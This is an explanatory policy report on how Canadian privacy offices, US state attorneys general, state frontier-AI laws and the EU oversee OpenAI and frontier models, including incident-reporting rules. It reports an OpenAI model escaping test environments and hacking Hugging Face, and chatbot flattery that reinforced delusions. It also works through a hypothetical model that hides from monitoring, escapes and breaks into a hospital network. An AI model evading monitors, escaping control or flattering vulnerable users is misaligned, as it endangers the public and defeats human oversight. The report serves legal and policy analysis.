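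OpenAI told the offices that it keeps old training datasets in a secure archive as a record for scientific purposes. The federal office thought this could be reasonable for lawfully collected data if OpenAI limited access and regularly reviewed whether it still needed each dataset. Quebec's law requires companies to destroy or anonymise personal information once it has served the purpose they collected it for. OpenAI had not specifically told users that it would keep their data as a historical record, so Quebec's commission found a continuing breach.

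### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI disagreed with the findings and maintained that it complied with the laws in most respects. It nevertheless made further commitments:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 6 May 2026, with the report | Publish and promote a blog post for Canadians, in English and French, on its privacy practices and the accuracy of its models |
| 6 August 2026 | Explain more plainly where its training data comes from |
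| 6 August 2026 | Warn users without an account, before their first message, that it may train on their chats and that they should not share sensitive information |
| 6 November 2026 | Make exported data easier to read and tell users how to challenge it |
| 6 November 2026 | Confirm that it has strong controls on archived datasets and does not use them to develop models |
| 6 November 2026 | Test a safeguard that makes its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' underage relatives |
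| Every quarter until it has met the other commitments | Report to the four offices, with evidence |

These commitments require much less of OpenAI than the offices originally recommended. The offices had recommended that OpenAI stop collecting training data from sources with a lot of personal information, such as social media and forums. They also recommended that it remove information collected without consent from its models, or show why it could not, and train future models only on information for which it had valid consent. OpenAI instead offered the filter and better explanations. It said it could not remove one person's data from a trained model because each piece of data has a small effect on billions of numerical settings.

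The federal office decided that the commitments met the intent of the recommendations. British Columbia and Alberta did not think the commitments were enough, but agreed to help monitor them. Quebec's commission will monitor them too, and it made its own recommendations, including that OpenAI turn off training on users' chats by default. OpenAI's list does not include this, although the warning for users without an account addresses one of the commission's other objections.

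### Since the report

The report contained no orders. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia had announced none in the case by 25 November 2026, according to its *Newsroom*. It is less clear whether Alberta or Quebec has issued any since May. Quebec's commission said it would consider OpenAI's progress before deciding whether to investigate further or issue orders.

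An order would be difficult to write. British Columbia and Alberta would first have to decide whether OpenAI had also trained its newer models unlawfully. They would then face the same problem they had with Clearview, which is that a web page seldom shows which province a person lives in. For now, the provinces' conclusion gives OpenAI a legal risk that it does not face from the federal office, but ChatGPT is presumably the same in Vancouver and Toronto.

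Both deadlines for OpenAI's commitments have passed, but it is not publicly clear whether the company met every commitment. Anyone can see whether ChatGPT shows a warning before the first message, but only the offices can check the controls on archived data, because OpenAI sends its quarterly reports to them.

British Columbia's office has also come into conflict with OpenAI in a separate investigation. On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in the province. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of worrying behaviour, but had not told the police. After press reports about the account, the office asked OpenAI for information about its policies and the shooter's interactions with ChatGPT.

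OpenAI did not provide the information, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The office opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce the documents in September. It is examining whether ChatGPT uses personal information appropriately in its answers, including whether those answers could influence what people do.

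In October, OpenAI asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Under a provincial rule, such an application suspends a commissioner's order. That rule may apply here, which would let OpenAI withhold the documents until the court decides. The dispute is about one office's power to obtain evidence and does not directly affect the joint findings, but a ruling for OpenAI could make it harder for British Columbia to investigate the company's newer models.

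Some of the evidence may become public through the courts. In early December, a California judge ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations as part of lawsuits by victims, their families and the British Columbia government, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). But the conversations would not resolve the commissioner's questions about OpenAI's internal policies.

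### Would a new federal law close the gap?

When the joint report came out, the federal government had not yet introduced a new privacy bill, and Scassa complained about the delay. The government introduced Bill C-36 about six weeks later. The bill would allow binding federal orders, which would remove one difference between the offices, but OpenAI could satisfy a new federal consent rule and still break the consent rules of British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec.

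An earlier federal bill, C-27, shows that adding a legitimate interest rule is not simple. The bill would have let companies use some personal information without consent for a legitimate interest, but this exception depended partly on what people would expect. Scassa thinks the exception would have been awkward to apply to OpenAI. The federal office would still have had to decide what the person who wrote an old forum post expected, and perhaps what the neighbour expected.

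British Columbia and Alberta have been waiting for Ottawa to act before reforming their own privacy laws, so a new federal law could lead to similar consent rules in all three jurisdictions. Quebec has already modernised its law, which required OpenAI to make the most changes to ChatGPT's defaults. Parliament could adopt Quebec's approach or one closer to Europe's legitimate interest. If it chose the European approach, companies would still need different privacy settings for users in Quebec.

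## 2025 to 2026: US state attorneys general and AI chatbots

Between June and October 2026, ten US states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, each in its own courts and under its own laws. The complaints largely repeat one another, and the Florida and Texas ones share phrases. By early December, no court seems to have ruled on the substance of any of the cases. If the results differ, it will probably be because judges and juries disagree or because only some states settle. California and Delaware have not sued, but in 2025 they used their supervisory power over charities to obtain safety commitments from OpenAI.

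### How attorneys general work together

A joint letter is the easiest step for attorneys general to take, since one or a few offices draft it and dozens of others sign. It has no legal force, but a company that receives one will find it harder to claim later that it did not know about a problem.

In a joint investigation, a few leading offices usually demand documents from the company and share them with the others under confidentiality agreements. If the states sue, they can file one complaint together in federal court or separate complaints in their own courts. A small group usually negotiates any settlement, and each attorney general then decides whether to sign it.

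States do not have to take part in any of this, and a state that signs a letter can stay out of the lawsuit. A state also does not have to follow another's result, because an Iowa court's interpretation of Iowa's consumer protection law does not bind a Kansas court. Canada's privacy offices also decide separately after a joint investigation, but they publish findings on whether the company broke the law. Attorneys general can only allege that it did, and a court has to decide.

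### From a letter about Instagram to an $18 billion settlement

The states' case against Meta went through all these stages. In May 2021, 44 attorneys general asked Meta, then called Facebook, to drop its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. Facebook paused the plan that September. In November, a bipartisan group of attorneys general announced an investigation into how Instagram affected young people.

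The investigation of Meta lasted almost two years. In October 2023, 33 states filed a joint complaint in a federal court in California, and nine other attorneys general sued separately on the same day. According to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial and resolved claims by nearly every state. Meta also promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. The process took a little over five years.

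New Mexico, acting alone, sued Meta and won at trial. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that a jury imposed $375 million in penalties because Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children. In August, a judge ordered another $567 million in relief, for a total of $942 million.

That is about $445 for each person in New Mexico, while $18 billion is about $55 for each person in the United States. The comparison overstates New Mexico's advantage, because Meta can appeal a judgment and the state could have lost at trial. But the $55 figure may also be too high, because $18 billion is the most Meta might pay under the settlement. An attorney general who is confident of winning therefore has a reason to stay out of a joint case, although most chose the safer course of joining.

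### The letters to AI companies

The chatbot cases began the same way. On 25 August 2025, a bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general wrote to twelve AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) describes the letter as a warning to stop harming children. The letter cited internal Meta documents under which the company's chatbots could flirt and play romantic roles with children as young as eight.

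In November, North Carolina's Democratic attorney general and Utah's Republican attorney general announced a task force with OpenAI and Microsoft to identify new risks and develop basic safeguards that AI companies could adopt. Participation is voluntary, and the task force cannot bind anyone.

A second bipartisan letter, with 42 signatories, followed in December. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025), the coalition wanted more quality control and other safeguards, particularly for vulnerable users who may not recognise the dangers of a chatbot. Its demands included pre-release tests for flattering or delusional answers, independent audits and a procedure for reporting harmful incidents. They were much more specific than those in August and covered adults as well as children.

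Kansas also wrote to AI companies on its own. Its attorney general, Kris Kobach, gave them until 30 January 2026 to explain how they kept users safe and complied with the state's age verification law. Companies that had exaggerated the safety of their products "may have to answer for it in Kansas", according to his press release. Kobach sued OpenAI less than nine months after the deadline.

In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to several computer networks and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the next large letter, 15 states demanded that OpenAI explain what had happened (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). All 15 attorneys general were Republicans, according to State AG Report's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Calling for OpenAI Transparency*.

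Platformer reports that 42 states, led by New York, are investigating OpenAI over product safety and privacy. That is nearly as many states as signed the letters, but far fewer have gone to court.

### Florida's ten claims

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the case in rural Highlands County on 1 June 2026 against five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally. State prosecutors had already opened a separate criminal investigation after reviewing chat logs, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*.

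The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it was neither. It quotes the company's claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and advertisements in which the chatbot helps run a farm or gives health advice. The advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT can be wrong. Florida contrasts this marketing with examples of false answers and of conversations that the state says encouraged suicide or violence.

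Much of the case concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI has admitted gave "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers. The complaint names five people who used it "to devastating effect", including Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in April 2025, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter in British Columbia. Since some of the main examples come from outside Florida, other states can use the same evidence with little change.

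Florida makes ten claims, which fall into four groups:

- Four rely on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and cover unfair, unconscionable and deceptive conduct and the collection of children's data.
- Four concern the product itself: negligence, gross negligence, defective design and failure to warn.
- One is for fraudulent misrepresentation, against the OpenAI entities but not Altman.
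- One treats ChatGPT as a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or safety of the community.

The claims about the product go further than those about marketing, because a judge could find that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT badly even if the company had described every risk accurately. Florida would first have to establish that a chatbot counts as a product under the state's liability law.

Florida's claim about children's data uses federal law in an unusual way. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to notify parents and get their consent before collecting data from children under 13. State attorneys general can enforce COPPA directly, but only in federal court. Florida argues that breaking COPPA is an unfair practice under the state's own act, and it expressly states that it is not bringing a federal claim. This makes it harder for OpenAI to move the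 case to federal court, where judges could combine it with similar cases.

Florida alleges that children can enter a false date of birth, and the Italian authority had already objected to the lack of age checks. Florida also alleges that OpenAI starts collecting data from people without accounts before they have seen any terms. Quebec's privacy commission had raised a similar objection, about a notice that appeared only after the first message. Both regulators treated these as privacy problems, while Florida treats them as unfair business practices.

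Florida wants damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a permanent order against the practices it describes. A violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. OpenAI received both of the 2025 letters, which could help Florida prove that any later violations were wilful.

On 28 September, Uthmeier also asked for a temporary injunction. It would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. He argued that the company had admitted it could not regulate its own technology, according to Perry's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

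### Eight more states, then Texas

On 14 October 2026, eight other states sued OpenAI. The attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia announced their cases together at the Iowa Capitol, according to Opsahl's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). Texas followed on 23 October.

| State | Court | Main laws | Remedies sought |
|---|---|---|---|
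| Florida | Highlands County | Consumer protection act, product liability, negligence, fraud and public nuisance | Up to $10,000 per wilful violation, damages, no ChatGPT for minors, no new models without third-party guardrails |
| Arkansas | Faulkner County | Deceptive Trade Practices Act, Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act | $10,000 per violation, another $10,000 if it hurt an older or disabled person, repayment of users, damages, limits on advanced models |
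| Nebraska | State court | Consumer Protection Act, Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act, Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act | Penalties and changes to ChatGPT |
| Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana and West Virginia | Each state's own courts | Consumer protection laws | Penalties and changes to ChatGPT |
| Texas | Collin County | Deceptive Trade Practices Act, Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act | $10,000 per violation, no ChatGPT for minors, independent safety reviews |

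All eight complaints filed on 14 October allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. The states allege that it then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. Nebraska also cites research suggesting that the chatbot harms critical thinking, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026).

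Arkansas's 73-page complaint goes beyond chatbots. Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026) reports that the complaint cites the Hugging Face incident and other cases in which OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments. Arkansas wants a court to halt tests of OpenAI's most advanced models until independent monitors have verified the company's safeguards. It also wants a ban on self-improving models until OpenAI demonstrates that their behaviour will fit human values. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the other suits also seek this ban.

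The Texas petition contains the clearest evidence of copying. Texas accuses OpenAI of offering a product that "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), and Florida's complaint contains the same words. Both also attribute OpenAI's growth to "a web of deceit", although Texas values the company at over $1.4 trillion and Florida, writing in June, at over $850 billion.

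Texas, however, left out most of Florida's claims. Its lawsuit relies on two statutes and does not allege negligence or public nuisance. It seeks remedies close to Florida's, and WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims, Seeks ChatGPT Ban* (2026) lists a ban on ChatGPT for Texas minors among them.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will continue to improve them. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards and parental controls. ChatGPT is meant for people aged 13 and over, and those under 18 need a parent's permission. The company says that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or practical tasks.

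These figures do not refute the states' main allegation. An average of 15 minutes is compatible with a small number of teenagers talking to ChatGPT for hours, and the attorneys general are most worried about these teenagers. The new protections are more relevant to whether a court needs to order changes than to whether OpenAI misled people before introducing the protections.

Platformer expects OpenAI to repeat three of Meta's arguments: the First Amendment protects what ChatGPT writes, the people harmed were already in crisis, and the company has added strong protections over the past year. The First Amendment argument is probably weaker against the marketing claims, because the amendment does not protect misleading advertising. It could be stronger against Florida's claim that OpenAI designed a chatbot that gives harmful answers. The same defence could therefore succeed against some of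 Florida's claims and fail against another state's whole case.

Clearview, which had no customers in Vermont, avoided that state's suit on jurisdictional grounds. OpenAI is less likely to do so in Florida, which alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, including thousands in Highlands County. Jurisdiction over Altman is less certain because he lives in California, and Florida has to show that he personally took part in conduct directed at the state.

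OpenAI also argues that safety policies should cover "the entire AI industry — not just one company". This is a reasonable objection to making policy through lawsuits, since an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors. But it is not a legal defence, because a company that deceives its customers cannot excuse itself by showing that others do the same. Meta's settlement did have some effect on other companies, because Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar protections.

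There is little to report from the courts. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists Florida's request for an injunction as under deliberation, and no decision seems to be public.

### When one state's order applies everywhere

OpenAI could obey different orders about some ChatGPT features in each state. If Florida banned the service for minors and Idaho did not, the company could check ages only in Florida, much as it introduced age checks only in Italy in 2023. This would be inconvenient and people could get around the checks, but the two states' decisions would not conflict.

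An order to stop developing a model, by contrast, would in effect apply to the whole country, because OpenAI trains and tests a model once and then offers it everywhere. It could not stop testing only an Arkansas version. If an Arkansas judge halted the tests and a Montana judge refused to, OpenAI would have to follow the Arkansas order, and people in Montana would wait for the new model too.

A state judge may hesitate to do this for that reason. The consumer protection laws in these cases mainly govern how companies treat consumers, and an unreleased OpenAI model has no consumers yet. Arkansas would have to explain why a test in a California laboratory deceives or endangers people in Arkansas. The Hugging Face incident helps Arkansas's argument because it shows that a model can affect outsiders before its release, but Hugging Face is a company, not an Arkansas consumer.

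### California and Delaware bargain over OpenAI's structure

California and Delaware had a more direct way to influence how OpenAI develops its models. A nonprofit controlled the company and had to use its assets for its charitable mission. The nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of both states could oppose a restructuring that diverted those assets.

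In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public mission as well as its shareholders' profits. Under the plan, OpenAI's nonprofit would have lost control. In May 2025, after discussions with attorneys general Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. That September, Bonta and Jennings also wrote to the company about the safety of young users, following reports of deaths linked to ChatGPT.

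Both let the restructuring go ahead on 28 October 2025. Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, while Jennings issued a statement that she did not object, based on commitments from the company. The main terms are similar:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
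- A safety committee that belongs to the Foundation can require changes to a model or stop its release.
- OpenAI has to tell the attorneys general in advance about important changes to its governance.

The differences are smaller. California's memorandum commits OpenAI to continue reducing risks to teenagers, and Bonta also announced that the company had promised to stay in California. Jennings emphasised the Foundation's independence, including a requirement that the head of the safety committee sit on the Foundation's board but not on the corporation's.

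These terms protect people in every state, because a decision to stop a release applies everywhere. Two attorneys general obtained them within a year and without a trial. The other 48 had no say, and Florida's takes a very different view of the restructuring. The state's complaint presents it as a step in OpenAI's pursuit of profit, since it removed the cap on investors' returns.

The terms also depend heavily on OpenAI's own people. The safety committee is part of the Foundation, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board. The Hugging Face incident happened during testing, about nine months after the restructuring, so a power to stop releases would not have prevented it. Arkansas and Florida are asking for outside checks of OpenAI's safeguards, which would be a much stronger control if a court granted them.

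### How far the states really differ

The ten states that have sued so far allege the same conduct, rely mostly on laws against deceiving consumers and ask for similar penalties. Differences in the wording of their laws matter most for children. Arkansas and Texas have laws on children's privacy or safety online, Nebraska has one on how companies design services for children, and Florida has to rely on the standard in COPPA. A court could find that OpenAI collected data unlawfully under one of these laws and reach no conclusion under another.

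Similar laws can also produce very different penalties. Suppose juries in two states each find that OpenAI misled a million people, and both states allow $10,000 per violation. If one judge counts each user as a violation, the maximum is $10 billion. If the other counts each misleading advertisement and there were 50 of them, the maximum is $500,000. No common court of appeal could settle the difference, because each state's supreme court has the last word on that state's laws.

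The attorneys general differ more in whether they sue. Of the ten who have sued, nine are Republicans and one, Arizona's Kris Mayes, is a Democrat. Xinhua calls the suits of 14 October bipartisan, while Platformer sees "a notable partisan cast". Platformer's description is closer, since only one of the eight attorneys general in those suits is a Democrat. The attorneys general in the 2023 Meta litigation were much more evenly split between Republicans and Democrats.

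Political ambition may partly explain the timing. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) notes that Texas's attorney general was running for the US Senate with the support of Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI. The Texas case closely follows Florida's, so these political ties do not make it weak. But voters in other states might reasonably wonder why Texas sued OpenAI in the last weeks of a campaign.

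If New York's group consists of 42 states, at least 32 of the other 40 states are investigating OpenAI without having sued it. They may be waiting for evidence, hoping for a joint settlement like Meta's or watching how the first cases go. California and Delaware also have an agreement to enforce, which gives them another way to put pressure on the company. The public record does not show which of these reasons matters most.

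Support for AI also does not explain which attorneys general sue. When Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, announced his case, he said that the United States "must win the race for artificial intelligence" (Adams, 2026, *Nebraska Attorney General sues OpenAI, creator of ChatGPT, for harming children*). He argued that AI companies should not deceive their customers in a rush for market share.

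### Reading a settlement without findings

Most multistate cases end in a settlement in which the company admits no wrongdoing. If OpenAI settles, the public will learn what it agreed to change and how much it paid, but probably not whether ChatGPT broke any state's law.

The settlement amount is a poor guide to that question. A company may pay a large sum because it expects to lose, because a trial would reveal embarrassing documents, or because ten trials cost more than one agreement. New Mexico's verdict came months before Meta settled with the other states, and it probably raised the amount Meta paid by showing what a jury might do. The settlement therefore partly reflects the strength of New Mexico's evidence and law, even in states whose own cases were weaker.

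The promised changes are more informative because they show what the company considers feasible. A company rarely agrees to a safeguard that would ruin its product. If OpenAI accepted independent safety reviews in Texas, for example, it would struggle to argue in Arkansas that they were impossible. Canadian regulators used Clearview's concessions in Illinois this way.

A common settlement would also hide disagreements between the states. Every state that signed would get the same safeguards, whether or not its courts would have ordered them, and no judge would have to decide how a consumer protection law written for human sellers applies to a chatbot. The next AI company to face these claims could copy the safeguards but would have little guidance on what the law requires.

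## 2025 to 2027: ways to keep the oversight of frontier models consistent

The ten states suing OpenAI rely mostly on general consumer protection laws. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws specifically for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the EU has its own rules for them. All four require developers to report serious incidents, so one incident could soon come before regulators in three states and in Brussels. The three state laws share most of their wording, which removes one cause of divergence, but each state will still interpret that wording for itself.

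### The four sets of rules

The other two states borrowed heavily from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large frontier developers and must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly tell the state about risks from using their models internally.

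A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would do this by helping to make weapons of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

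New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, bring the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definitions as California's law but creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs.

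Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It uses the same definitions but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028.

In the EU, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. They can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or in another way (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

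| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting starts | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Training threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
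| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on severity |
| Who seeks or imposes penalties for failing to report | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

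The three states require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with a large enough model could therefore break the reporting rule without risking a fine under these laws.

Lawyers disagree about how uniform the three laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them substantially harmonised and a "de facto national compliance standard", while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The laws are more alike in their definitions than in their deadlines, recipients and audits.

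The laws will affect people far outside the three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that they apply to any developer whose models are available to users in those states, including every major one. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026).

### One incident, six recipients

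Suppose a Californian company called Northlight earns $2 billion a year and sells a model that it trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers discover that, during an internal security test, a copy of the model hid its activity from the monitoring software, left the test environment and broke into the network of a company that runs software for hospitals. Hospitals in Chicago and Lyon have lost their scheduling systems. A patient in Chicago received medicine hours late and is now in intensive care.

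If Northlight has signed the EU Code and the incident qualifies everywhere, it owes these reports:

| Deadline | Recipient | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | The police or another suitable authority | All three states allow 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Wednesday 3 March | AI Office | The Code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
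| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York's office | 72 hours |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Illinois's emergency management agency and its attorney general | 72 hours |
| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |

The deadline for reporting to Brussels depends on the kind of harm. The two-day limit covers disruption of critical infrastructure, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), but BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* specifies that the disruption must be "serious and irreversible". If the Lyon hospital recovers within hours, Northlight could argue that it faces only the five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach, and report on Saturday 6 March. It must then update the AI Office every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to Future of Life Institute's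 *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

The deadlines differ, but Northlight can meet them all by writing one report on Tuesday and sending it to every regulator. The three states' reporting forms must ask for the same four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center already runs an online portal for these reports.

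### Where regulators could classify it differently

It is harder to say whether Northlight had to report at all. The three states define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
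- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens during a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Northlight's incident probably meets the third definition, but that depends on how regulators interpret "causing". New York's office might reason that the patient would have received the medicine on time if the model had stayed in its test environment. California's attorney general might blame the hospital for having no backup system. Both readings are plausible, and a court in one state would not have to follow a court in the other.

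If the patient had been unharmed, probably only the fourth definition would apply. Northlight was testing the model's security, and its regulators could disagree about whether it had designed the test to provoke deception. They would also have to judge how much the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 apparently injured nobody either, so a similar breach in 2027 might not count as a critical safety incident in any of the three states.

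The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader in this respect because it includes serious harm to property or the environment and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the hospitals lost $20 million and nobody was hurt, Northlight could have to report the incident to the EU but not to California.

Regulators could also disagree about when the reporting period began. Suppose Northlight knows about the outage on 1 March, but doctors confirm only on 8 March that it harmed the patient. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour period starts when Northlight has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, which could be 1 March. In California, the company could say that it discovered the incident on 8 March and report as late as 23 March. A report sent on 9 March could therefore be late in New York and Illinois but two weeks ahead of California's deadline.

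Finally, some laws might not cover the model itself. If Northlight had trained it with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the EU would presume systemic risk, but the three states' laws would not apply.

These disagreements have different causes, so no single reform would deal with them all. Governments have tried or proposed five main designs.

### Joint investigation with separate findings

California, New York and Illinois could question Northlight together, examine the same logs and publish one account of the facts, while each applied its own law. Canada's privacy commissioners support this method and have made it permanent. The best evidence for it is their Clearview investigation, in which four offices agreed on the facts and the main violations. The American laws are also more alike than the Canadian ones, so the states would have fewer legal reasons to disagree.

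The method's main failure is that regulators can agree on the facts and still reach different results, as they did in their four conclusions about ChatGPT. It can also be slow, since that investigation took three years.

American regulators might have trouble sharing evidence. New York's office may send incident reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. California's and Illinois's laws list only the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies as recipients. It is unclear whether a New York agency counts as an appropriate state agency, so New York might share its file at the start of a joint investigation and receive nothing in return. Northlight could solve this by agreeing to disclosure, but a less cooperative company would have little reason to agree.

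### A lead authority with binding dispute resolution

Under this design, one state's regulator would handle Northlight's case for the others. California would be the obvious choice because the company is based there. It would draft a decision, New York and Illinois could object, and a board of state regulators would settle any dispute. No such board exists, and the states would probably have to create one through a formal agreement, which might need Congress's approval.

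The EU's legislators still support the lead-authority model for privacy and have tried to repair it with deadlines that apply from 2027. The best evidence for the model is the WhatsApp case, in which other authorities' objections led to a fine several times higher than Ireland had proposed. The model's main failure is that other authorities can do nothing when the lead authority produces no draft decision, as has happened with ChatGPT's launch.

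An American version could concentrate cases even more than the European one, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California. The other states would depend on how many investigators California was willing to pay for.

States designing a new system could also decide in advance who handles breaches that ended before a company had a lead authority. The legal scholars Christakis and Monga want the EU's Court of Justice to settle this question. The states could agree, for example, that the state that opened a case keeps it even if the company moves.

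### One central regulator: the EU's AI Office

The EU made oversight more centralised for frontier models than for privacy. The Commission has sole authority over general-purpose models and acts through the AI Office, so a developer cannot change its regulator by opening an office in another member state, such as Ireland. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and to order recalls.

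The AI Act already let the AI Office supervise an AI system, such as a chatbot, if one company had developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the act, widened this role, as the Council of the EU (2026) explains in the recitals of the final text. The office's exclusive competence now also covers systems whose model comes from another company in the same group. The Commission gains the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The office's exclusive competence and new enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

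If Northlight sells a chatbot built on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If an unrelated Spanish company builds a tutoring app on the same model, the AI Office supervises the model, but a Spanish authority supervises the app. National authorities also remain responsible for some systems in sectors with specialised supervision, as the European Parliament notes in its summary. A hospital that uses Northlight's chatbot also remains under national supervision because it is outside Northlight's group.

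Reports also go through separate channels. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes incidents involving general-purpose models, which developers report to the AI Office, from those involving "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or education. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. If Northlight's model had also copied patients' records, data protection authorities would have a case under the GDPR, which the AI Office does not enforce.

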